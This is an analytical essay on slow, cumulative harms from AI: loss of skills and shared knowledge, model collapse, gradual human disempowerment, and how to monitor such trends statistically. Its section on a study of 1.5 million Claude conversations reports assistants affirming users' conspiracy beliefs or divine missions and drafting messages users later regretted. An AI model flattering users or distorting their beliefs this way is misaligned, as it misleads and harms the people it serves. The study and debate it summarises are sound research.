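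A smaller case shows that a community can shrink while its output grows. Hobbyists who reconstruct the source code of old video games used to spend years on a single game, and shared their progress on a site called decomp.dev. By October 2026 AI could do most of this work, because a computer can check automatically whether the reconstructed code matches the original. More games were being rebuilt than ever, yet the site announced its closure that month and said AI had broken the community side of the hobby, as 404 Media reported. People who only want the code have gained, but hobbyists have lost teaching and companionship that came with the work and that nobody had measured.

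Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model how far such a decline could go. People in the model need general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with a particular patient. By working on their own cases they learn about both, and a little of what they learn adds to the general knowledge that everyone shares. AI gives them good advice about the specific case, so they make less effort and contribute less. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, simplify the process to one equation:

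G(t+1) = (1 − δ)G(t) + λe

Here G is the stock of general knowledge, δ is the share that goes out of date each year, e is people's average effort, and λ is the amount of knowledge each unit of effort adds. If 5% goes out of date each year and people add 4 units of knowledge a year, the stock settles at 80. If AI then halves their effort, the stock falls toward 40 but is still at 64 after ten years.

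General knowledge helps people make sense of their own cases, so as it declines, they gain less from their own effort and put in even less. Acemoglu and colleagues show that this feedback can drive general knowledge to zero if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people cut back their effort sharply in response. In this model, somewhat less accurate advice can leave people better off in the long run, and better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

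Kallel and El Louadi argue that the result depends mainly on how sharply people cut back, which nobody has yet measured. Professional duty or curiosity may keep people working on hard problems, and the effort they save may go into other work that adds to public knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi also point out that programmers may still be working through the same problems in private chats or company documents, in which case the knowledge has moved rather than disappeared. The effect is much the same for anyone without access to those records, although AI companies may be able to learn from the records.

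Acemoglu and colleagues also question the assumption that AI cannot add general knowledge. They mention protein design as a field where it already has, and in an extension of their model, AI-generated data keeps the stock of general knowledge above zero. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats each generation separately, although older people usually pass on what they know. This overlap between generations would slow the loss, but in Lovett's account it also makes the loss hard to notice.

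### Training AI on its own output

As people write less in public, AI-written text makes up more of what future models can learn from. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Nature* that training on such text can degrade a model. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on text generated by the first, and continued in this way. Successive models first lost rare content and eventually produced nonsense. The researchers called this "model collapse".

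Rare content disappears because each sample misses some of it. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain bird, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 mentions the bird. If none does, the next model can't learn about it or pass it on. After five rounds, the chance that the bird has disappeared is about 73%.

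This assumes that each round replaces all the earlier text, but developers keep old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the data are replaced. If new data are added to the old, each round adds less error than the last (1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, relative to the first), so the total never exceeds about 1.64 times the first round's error. Their experiments with language and image models gave similar results. In Shumailov and colleagues' study, keeping 10% of the original data prevented most of the damage.

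Later work has qualified this reassurance without overturning it. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) found that even 1% of poor synthetic data in a training set can stop a model from improving as the set grows. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that selecting the better synthetic examples avoids the problem. Selection is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in much of programming and mathematics. So model collapse now looks like a manageable engineering problem. But keeping old data only preserves what people have already written down. If a company releases a new programming tool in 2027 and nobody discusses its faults in public, even a perfect archive of Stack Overflow will not contain answers about them. AI systems would have to find those answers by testing the tool, or learn them from private conversations.

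### Whether the lost skills will be needed

Many skills have disappeared without much harm. Few people can do long division quickly or navigate by the stars, and most never need to. If AI becomes better than any doctor at finding adenomas and is always available, it will matter little whether doctors can find them unaided. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* says that research on earlier technologies mostly gives little reason to expect a general loss of ability.

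Yao replies that human skill still matters where AI is unavailable or makes mistakes. Someone has to recognise the mistakes, and the people who learned with AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial were worst at this. Yao's reply becomes weaker as AI improves and systems begin to check one another's work. Lovett accepts that if AI no longer needed human oversight, the problem would be displaced workers rather than a loss of experts. (People whose work nobody needs may also lose economic and political influence, which is a separate harm.) But employers are deciding now how many beginners to train, and the result will last for decades. Training too many wastes some money and some people's time, while training too few would create a shortage that takes at least ten years to correct if AI turns out to need expert supervision.

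AI could also train people faster than the old junior jobs did. In a trial with 194 physics students at Harvard, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that those who used a carefully designed AI tutor learned more than twice as much as those in an interactive class, and in less time. They tested the students right after each lesson, so the trial does not show how much the students remembered later. Some benefits do last when the AI is unavailable. Yao cites a study in which call-centre staff still worked faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they first used it.

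Other results are less impressive. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm but did not raise exam grades above those of students without AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes this as the general pattern in earlier work on AI that withholds answers. People also may not choose such a tutor. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 61% of participants with access to AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, even though it could also have given them hints.

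People seem more likely to use AI in a way that teaches them if they will later have to perform without it. Yao followed 10,419 users of the competitive programming website Codeforces and looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among ordinary users, those with stronger signs improved less, by about 6% of the average gain. Among users who had qualified for contests that ban AI, the difference was not significant. Yao could not observe AI use directly, and people who qualify for such contests are unusually able and motivated, so the ban may not explain why the two groups differed.

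## Gradual loss of human influence over economies and states

If AI systems one day do most work better than people, workers could lose bargaining power as well as skills. Employers negotiate with workers partly because workers can strike, and governments need the cooperation of the people who pay taxes and serve in the army. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

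### The argument in five premises

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because these systems need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI weakens that need by offering a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role.
3. Competition penalises anyone who holds back. Those who keep people in roles that AI fills better eventually lose their place to those who don't.
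4. Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more of them.
5. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and they may have no way to recover. Kulveit and colleagues think even extinction is plausible, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources.

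Ordinary deployments drive this process by reducing a shared stock, in this case other people's need for human cooperation. A shipping company that replaces its dispatchers with AI cuts its costs, and a ministry that has AI draft its regulations finishes them sooner. Neither decision noticeably changes who runs the country. But suppose a general strike would halt 80% of a country's output, and 10,000 employers of equal size each automate their work. Each employer reduces the effect of a strike by 0.008 percentage points, too little for a minister to notice. Together they make a strike ineffective for all workers, including those who had no say in any of the decisions.

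### Collapse after many small disruptions

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another gradual route to disaster. An existential risk threatens human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Most writing on AI has treated such risks as "decisive", meaning sudden catastrophes caused by a very capable system. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" kind, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

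A power grid shows how gradual decline could make a system fail under a shock it would once have survived. Suppose the grid has ten plants and needs seven. A storm that disables two leaves eight, which is enough. If years of neglect have already put two plants out of service, the same storm leaves six and causes a blackout. Nobody loses power during the neglect, so a record of past blackouts would not show the growing risk.

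Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2035. Fake videos and constant surveillance have destroyed trust, criminals can get into important networks through household devices, and AI trading has made markets unstable. Then a cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Criminals and governments intentionally cause much of the damage in this story, so only part of it is cumulative harm. Reasonable deployments contribute by connecting more equipment to the same networks and leaving fewer alternatives when those networks fail.

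Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is an awkward example, though, because international connections also helped the world recover from it, partly through science and trade. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as realistic and proposes computer simulations, but until someone builds and tests them, there is little basis for saying how likely such a collapse is.

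In Kasirzadeh's scenario, everyone would recognise the disaster when it came. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that may involve no disaster for a long time. Economic output could grow every year while strikes and elections gradually stopped mattering. The two scenarios also need different safeguards, because spare power plants and fewer connections between networks would help a society survive a shock but would not make a government listen to citizens it no longer needed.

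### Whether governments serve people because they need them

The essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions Kulveit and colleagues' starting assumption that institutions now serve people well enough for people to correct them when they go wrong. If that assumption is too generous, the rest of their argument needs re-examining, including any remedy that relies on those institutions.

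Countries that depend on oil revenue offer the closest real test of whether states that need their citizens less also represent them less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state funded by AI profits with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and spend heavily on their citizens. These two countries are better evidence for the argument about representation, since neither lets its citizens choose the government.

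Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one. So representation can survive for at least half a century after a government acquires another large source of income. But Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals, build its roads and defend its borders. No country has yet stopped needing its people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to see how much that need protects them.

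For an economy to grow without workers, AI might have to replace their savings as well as their labour. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) points out that workers' savings pay for new machines, so an economy could automate all its production and still depend on those savings to expand. The paper calls the point at which further automation no longer needs them "automation breakaway". It also finds that the total amount of human work can shrink while the remaining jobs stay valuable. So far, the clearest effect of AI on employment is less hiring of beginners in some occupations, which is well short of breakaway.

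### Owners and voters who no longer work

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that people can keep their wealth without working. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, competition from new copies would push those wages down to the cost of running them, so the systems could save little. Governments could also tax AI income and give the money to people.

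Few people own much capital, so Davidson expects this to concentrate power among a few people instead of taking it from everyone. Davidson guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of making AI do what people want, all humans losing power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend).

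Kulveit replied in the comments that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. A co-author added that losing your savings is bearable if you can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. Spreading ownership is also difficult. The co-author noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Another commenter pointed out that these investment rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, and that the barrier disappears once a company sells shares to the public.

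These replies show that most people's wealth would be less secure, but they don't show that AI systems would end up with it instead of a few rich people. For someone who owns little, the difference may not matter much. Davidson agrees that economic competition could disempower most people without anyone plotting it. The main disagreement is over whether the few people still in power would lose control as well.

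People could also keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute the gains from automation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) implies that these rights may stop controlling anything. In its scenario, set around 2049, officials repeatedly bypass human judgement, which leaves their institutions less able to exercise it. Elections continue, but eventually nobody has the expertise or standing to challenge an AI decision.

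Kulveit offers the British monarchy as a precedent. The tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how much it collects or how the government spends it. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed after trying to overrule Parliament and James II was deposed. This history suggests that a transfer of power would be visible and contested, but also that those losing power could see it happening and still fail to stop it.

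### Whom AI advisers would serve

Davidson's main reason for optimism is that people could have loyal AI advisers. A president or company head could ask a truthful, highly capable system whether the present course would end in disaster. Citizens could each have an AI that represented their political interests. If AI serves its users, handing decisions to it might even increase their control, because it could pursue their aims more competently than they can.

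Kulveit expects AI systems in government to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. An agency's AI would follow the agency's rules and serve its interests, and the officials above it might end up approving whatever it produced. Making the AI loyal to the president personally would be a step from a republic towards a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist.

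Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would ignore the state's formal duty to protect its people. Nobody in the exchange fully answered him, though a co-author said that trustworthy AI may perform considerably worse than the alternatives. Competition could then stop people from using it even if developers knew how to build it. Another reply was that political leaders already appoint bad advisers when they could have good ones.

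People may also prefer an adviser who flatters them. Davidson describes a possible future in which companies stop offering truthful AI because customers dislike its answers, but doubts that market pressure against truthfulness would be that strong. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on this from real use.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and Douglas and Duvenaud had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from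 "none" to "severe".

The most common severe problem was severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases, the assistant agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
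|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values, often with regret | 0.018% |

People in the last row had often sent a partner or relative a message the AI had drafted, then told the assistant that the message did not sound like them.

The problems were mostly in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

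Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, especially from about June. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, but ratings were well below average where users had acted on the AI's advice and shown signs of regret. People may like an assistant that agrees with them until they see the consequences. Training models on quick ratings could therefore reward such behaviour, although one of Anthropic's rating models neither encouraged nor discouraged it much in a separate test.

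The rates are uncertain. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they missed anyone who regretted the advice later and never mentioned it. Over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The rise over time may reflect a change in who gives ratings, or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. The study also covers only one company's assistant.

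The study's main limitation for the wider argument is that it measures influence over people's private lives and does not directly measure whether citizens are losing influence over governments or companies. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link, which they did not test. Before AI replaces people entirely, people working with AI may outcompete those working alone. If the combined work reflects the users' values less faithfully, the economy could drift away from what people want. The study gives some support to the worry that people will choose pleasing advisers over truthful ones, though Sharma and colleagues found no serious problem in the great majority of conversations.

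### Whether people could reverse course

Davidson argues that a gradual loss leaves time to respond. People will understand the problem better once it starts, and they can use AI to help solve it. If everyone is losing power, they all have a reason to act. Davidson also notes that a few dozen people lead the most important AI companies and countries, which should make agreement easier.

In the example of the thousand firms, self-interest would have led each firm to hold back if only two had shared the damage, but not if four had. So even a few dozen leaders would need an agreement. Davidson thinks they could reach one because they deal with each other repeatedly. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that there is no obviously fair way to divide the gains from cooperation, and that some leaders may accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards.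 Such bargains would put pressure on the other leaders. Even if a few leaders control the most advanced models, millions of organisations decide how to use them.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people might not respond in time because they would have to act through the same institutions they were losing influence over. For example, a government might try to protect jobs while the companies replacing workers were gaining influence over its laws and over public opinion.

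But mutual reinforcement does not always produce a runaway loss. Suppose that each unit of influence people lose in one area causes a further loss of g units elsewhere. The total after one initial loss is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

for any g below 1. If g is 0.5, the losses stop at 2 units. If it is 0.9, they stop at 10, and if it is 1 or more, they never stop. Protest and regulation would lower g. Kulveit and colleagues explain why it is above zero but provide no measurement to show that it is anywhere near 1.

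Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticizes both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for including feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and public hostility to AI. Jedlička expects major conflict, perhaps before AI becomes powerful enough to cause the predicted harm, because people respond to what they think is coming. That makes a smooth, gradual loss of human power less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome, since people can lose a conflict or use it to justify giving more power to a state that relies on AI.

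The most demanding premise is that the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever restoring it. People often delegate decisions but keep the power to change the goals or take the decisions back. A shareholder who leaves every daily decision to a manager, for example, can still vote to replace the manager. Counting the decisions AI makes is therefore not enough to show that people have permanently lost influence.

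### Observations that would count for or against

| Premise | Would support it | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people because they need them | Governments that come to live on AI profits weaken elections or cut services | Such governments remain as responsive as before |
| Competition penalises restraint | Organisations that keep people in charge lose customers or funding | They do as well as their rivals, or laws protect them at a modest cost |
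| Losses reinforce one another | Job losses lead to weaker unions and laws that favour more automation | Job losses lead to protests and laws that restore workers' influence |
| The loss is irreversible | Organisations try to take decisions back from AI and can't | They take decisions back when they want to |

Attempts to stop relying on AI would test the argument better than trends in employment or income. A city that tried to take welfare decisions back from AI, for instance, might find out within months whether it still had staff who could make them, so nobody would have to wait for a whole country to lose control to test the argument. A fall in employment would not settle much by itself, because Davidson also expects people to stop earning wages. Rising incomes would not refute the argument either, since people could grow richer while losing control.

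The idea is starting to reach the general public. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* reported that researchers believed the time to prepare is now. Public attention is the kind of reaction that Jedlička says these scenarios neglect. But it is weak evidence that anyone will act in time, as the delay in closing the northern cod fishery showed.

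## Detecting a cumulative harm early enough to act

People who want evidence of harm from AI often start with incident databases. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, and the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) counts over 1,600 reports in the AI Incident Database and more than 17,000 in the OECD monitor, which draws them from news outlets. These collections are useful for studying scams, crashes and abusive images, but they contain very little about cumulative harm because it doesn't happen on a particular day.

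### Why incident reports miss slow harms

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorted 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children by the harm they did to individuals and to society. Sexualisation was the most common individual harm, with 316 cases. Two of the societal harms in its list, "erosion of trust in public information" and "service quality erosion", had no cases.

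AI may still have harmed trust and services. Jiao and colleagues counted only discrete events or episodes that had become public, and a school that answers parents a little more slowly each term never produces one. The coding method also contributed to the empty categories, because each incident got only one code for harm to society. The two broader categories that contain the empty ones had 24 and 38 cases of other kinds.

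A slow harm can enter a database if it ends in a dramatic event. The same dataset includes the case of a fourteen-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. If he had only become lonelier, there would have been no incident to report. Jiao and colleagues point out that a conversation can end in such a death without any single reply crossing a safety threshold.

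Changing the definition of an incident would not help much, because the OECD's definition, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), already covers a "series of events" that leads to harm indirectly. But journalists rarely write about these series until something goes badly wrong. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes harms that rarely appear as individual incidents, such as the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that media coverage also skews incident databases towards large, English-speaking AI companies.

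Reporting laws have a similar gap. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, both assess incidents one at a time. One of the Californian thresholds is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. A chatbot that made a million people slightly lonelier would fall far below that threshold. By contrast, EU rules require banks to add up computer failures that share a root cause.

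Individual reports can reveal a wider pattern if someone analyses them together. In the United States, doctors and patients report health problems after vaccination to VAERS, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. One report of fever means little, but a cluster of similar reports may justify an investigation. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes the same approach for AI. This approach would work best for harms that people can tell they have suffered. If ten employers reject a job applicant because they all use the same model, the applicant has no way of knowing that there is anything to report.

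### Salience, attribution and measurement

Salience is the simplest of the three obstacles that Li and colleagues name. An engineer can copy a dangerous answer, reproduce it and assign someone to fix it, but there is no comparable record when a user gradually becomes less willing to consider other views.

Attributing a harm to an assistant is harder, because someone who grows more isolated while using one may be isolated because of it, may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot. The assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The amount of use was not randomised, so the trial can't show whether heavier use caused the difference.

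Whether researchers detect a harm depends partly on whose outcomes they measure, because an average may hide a minority whom AI harms badly. But anyone who searches many subgroups for harm is likely to find some by chance. With 20 independent subgroups and a 5% chance of a false finding in each, the chance of at least one is 64%.

### Setting up a monitoring system

Suppose a group of journals wants to know whether AI-written submissions are wearing out its volunteer reviewers. The first step is to define the shared resource precisely. The journals can count the people willing to review a paper and measure the share of invitations they accept.

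Next they need a baseline. Editorial software usually stores old invitations, so the journals could work out the average for 2015 to 2019, before chatbots were common and before the pandemic disrupted publishing. They should do this soon, because every change of software or record-keeping makes the old figures harder to recover.

Detecting a cumulative harm early requires measuring AI use and its effect together, as Denmark's DANMAP does for antibiotic use and resistance. If peer reviewers accept fewer invitations, the cause could be AI, but it could also be a growing number of journals or heavier teaching loads. Monthly figures for each field would help to separate these causes if they showed both the share of submissions written with AI help and the share of invitations that reviewers accept.

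Fields where authors use little AI can serve as a comparison group. If reviewers become equally reluctant there, AI is probably not the main cause. This comparison gets weaker as AI spreads, because eventually no such fields will be left, and tired reviewers may also decline to review papers in neighbouring fields. That is another reason to start early. The journals could also create a comparison by introducing a new policy on AI-written submissions at half of the titles, chosen at random.

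Finally, before anyone knows what the figures will show, the journals should commit to publishing them on fixed dates. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes what can happen otherwise. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont found that low doses of PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. By then the chemicals were in water supplies and people's blood.

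### How long a slow decline takes to detect

Even a well-run system needs time to detect a trend. Suppose reviewers accept 50% of invitations at first, and the true rate falls by 1 percentage point a year. Each reading varies at random, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The journals fit a straight line to the readings and test whether it slopes. They accept a 5% chance of announcing a trend that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

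With n equally spaced readings and random variation σ, the standard error of the slope is

σ √(12 / (n(n² − 1)))

To meet both conditions, the true slope b has to be about 2.8 times this standard error (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power). Rearranging gives

n(n² − 1) ≥ 12 × 2.8² × σ²/b²

For annual readings, b is 1 and the right-hand side is about 2,350. The journals need 14 readings, which give 2,730, because 13 give only 13 × 168 = 2,184. For monthly readings, b is 1/12, so the right-hand side rises to about 339,000 and the journals need 70 readings.

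| Measurement plan | Readings needed | Time from first to last reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 14 | 13 years |
| Monthly | 70 | 5 years 9 months |
| Monthly, with half the random variation | 44 | 3 years 7 months |
| Monthly, but each month's error partly carries over (correlation 0.5) | about 100 | just over 8 years |

Measuring twelve times as often shortens the wait by a little more than half, because the decline still needs time to build up. By the end of the wait, the acceptance rate has fallen by 13 points with yearly readings and by almost 6 with monthly ones. The last row is probably more realistic than the second, since a bad month for reviewers is often followed by another.

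A comparison group can shorten or lengthen the wait to detect a harm. If four-fifths of the random variance comes from shared causes, such as a recession, subtracting one group's readings from the other's removes that part, and 10 yearly readings are enough. If the two groups vary independently, subtraction adds their variances together, and the journals need 17 readings.

The choice of error rates matters as much. If the journals tested only for a fall and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, they would also need only 10 yearly readings. The usual 5% level suits a scientific claim but may be too strict for an early warning, especially if the first response to an alarm requires little money or effort. The journals also can't repeat an ordinary test every month and stop at the first positive result, because the chance of a false alarm would rise well above 5%. Continuous monitoring requires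 tests that account for repeated looks at the data.

### What the data available in 2026 can show

Nobody yet runs such a system for AI as a whole. Several sources provide parts of one.

| Source | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' usage reports | What people ask one company's products to do | Other companies' products, and effects outside the conversation |
| Government surveys | How many firms or people say they use AI | Use that respondents hide or don't know about, and most effects |
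| Government AI security institutes | What a model can do under test | How many people use it, and for what |
| Conversation histories that users donate | How the same person's use changes over time | People who would not volunteer, and effects on others |
| Public complaints | Problems that users notice and post about | Harm to people who don't know AI was involved |

Developers have the most detailed records, but they choose what to release. Even researchers who work with a developer, as Sharma and colleagues did, may be limited to studying single conversations for privacy reasons. Gomez and colleagues note that developers' disclosures are snapshots, and that companies define the harms differently, so nobody can add the figures together.

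How often people use AI for a purpose is also a poor guide to how much that use matters to them. An OpenAI study reported that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet in the week after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints about the change on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT involved emotional engagement. This comparison comes from *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 137,154 posts from the forum.

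Dai and colleagues also tested whether public posts could have given an early warning. Their software sorts posts into topics and raises an alert when a topic becomes clearly more common than in the past. The chance of a false alert stays below 10% however long the monitoring continues. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy began to rise soon after GPT-4o was released in May 2024. The software could have raised an alert by 29 October 2024, about six months before the model's excessive flattery became a public controversy.

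The test benefited from hindsight because the researchers already knew which topic would matter. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alert at about the same time, and probably nobody would have investigated it. Topics defined from the forum's first 16 weeks never produced an alert about therapy because they described the later posts too poorly. A monitor therefore needs regular updates, but each update makes new figures harder to compare with the old baseline. A rise in posts about therapy is also not the same as a rise in harm, since a fifth of the posts about therapy but not companionship described a positive effect.

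Rowe and colleagues used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts for reports of harm from AI, and it selected 575,000. Posts expressing grief over a discontinued AI companion appeared within days of a product change, far sooner than an incident database would have recorded the harm. But over 70% of the posts described harm to the writer, and harms to society as a whole were rare. A check of the model's selections found that about 30% were not about harm from AI. Reddit users are also younger, more often male and better educated than the general population. Such monitoring looks promising for detecting sudden changes that users dislike, but weak for detecting losses that nobody experiences personally, such as a shortage of trained lawyers in 2040.

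Developers of open-weight models may never see how people use them, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computers. Surveys can cover these models if respondents know what they are using. Researchers can also estimate how much text in public documents is AI-written, whichever model produced it, as they did with US consumer complaints. This method works for submissions and complaints but not for private conversations or for decisions such as whom to hire.

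### The cost in privacy

Following a harm over time often means linking one person's conversations, which may reveal an illness or a failing marriage. Summaries that cover many users are safer but can still leak personal details. *CanaryBench* (2026) gives the example of someone's email address appearing in a summary about the side effects of anxiety medication. People who fear such exposure may stop asking for help.

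Two methods can reduce the risk. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes scanning only the AI's replies for risky patterns, and warns against using the results to judge individual users. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), people chose to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories for payment, and the researchers received them without names. However, the AI's replies alone reveal less about how users respond, and people with the most to hide are the least likely to share their histories.

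Monitoring many shared stocks, though, doesn't require reading users' conversations. The journals can count accepted invitations, and a government can count trainee lawyers. They also need data on AI use, but only by field or occupation, which a survey can provide. Monitoring the stock itself is therefore a better starting point than monitoring users, except where the harm is to users' own beliefs or relationships.

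### Statistical warnings before a threshold

A steady decline is easier to plan for than a sudden collapse. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold, an effect known as critical slowing down. In 2009 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues drew wide attention to this effect as a possible warning of collapse that doesn't require knowing where the threshold lies.

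The office from the earlier queue example, which can read 100 items a week, behaves similarly. Suppose a busy spell leaves it with 100 extra items. If 80 normally arrive each week, it clears the extra items in five weeks. If 95 arrive, it needs 20 weeks, and another busy spell will probably come before it has caught up.

Slow recovery leaves two traces in the data. Each reading resembles the last one more closely (autocorrelation rises), and readings swing further from their average (variance rises). If a share a of each disturbance remains in the next period, and new disturbances have variance s², the variance of the readings is

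s²/(1 − a²)

When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this variance roughly quadruples, even though the disturbances themselves are no larger.

The best-known field test of early warning signals took place in a lake. Researchers added predatory fish over three years until the food web changed, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports that warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete. But the researchers were causing the change, so they knew it was coming.

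The signals have been less reliable elsewhere. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, constructed fairly simple ecological models that collapse without showing them first. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals and never collapse. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, write that the strength of the signal can also depend on how fast conditions change, at least in non-biological systems. That is a concern for AI, since adoption has been fast and few relevant records go back far.

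Researchers often test early warning signals, such as rising variance and autocorrelation, on historical collapses. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that were not approaching a threshold but sometimes collapsed by chance. When they looked only at the runs that had collapsed, many showed the same signals. Finding these signals before past collapses is therefore weak evidence that they can predict the next one.

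The title refers to a mistake prosecutors sometimes make in court, when they argue that a person who matches the evidence is probably guilty because few innocent people would match it. Suppose officials monitor 1,000 shared stocks, of which 20 are approaching a threshold. If the signal appears in 80% of those 20 and in 10% of the others, it gives 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only 14% of the warnings are correct.

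There is also no agreed level at which a signal means danger. The study *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that managers, unlike people who run simulations, don't know whether a population is about to crash. For AI, these signals could justify a closer look at a stock but hardly a restriction. They add little where someone can measure the stock and the demand on it directly, as in the queue.

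### Whether to act or wait

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology early on, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and households depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a publisher that tries AI screening can drop it after a year, but after ten years it may have no staff who could do the work.

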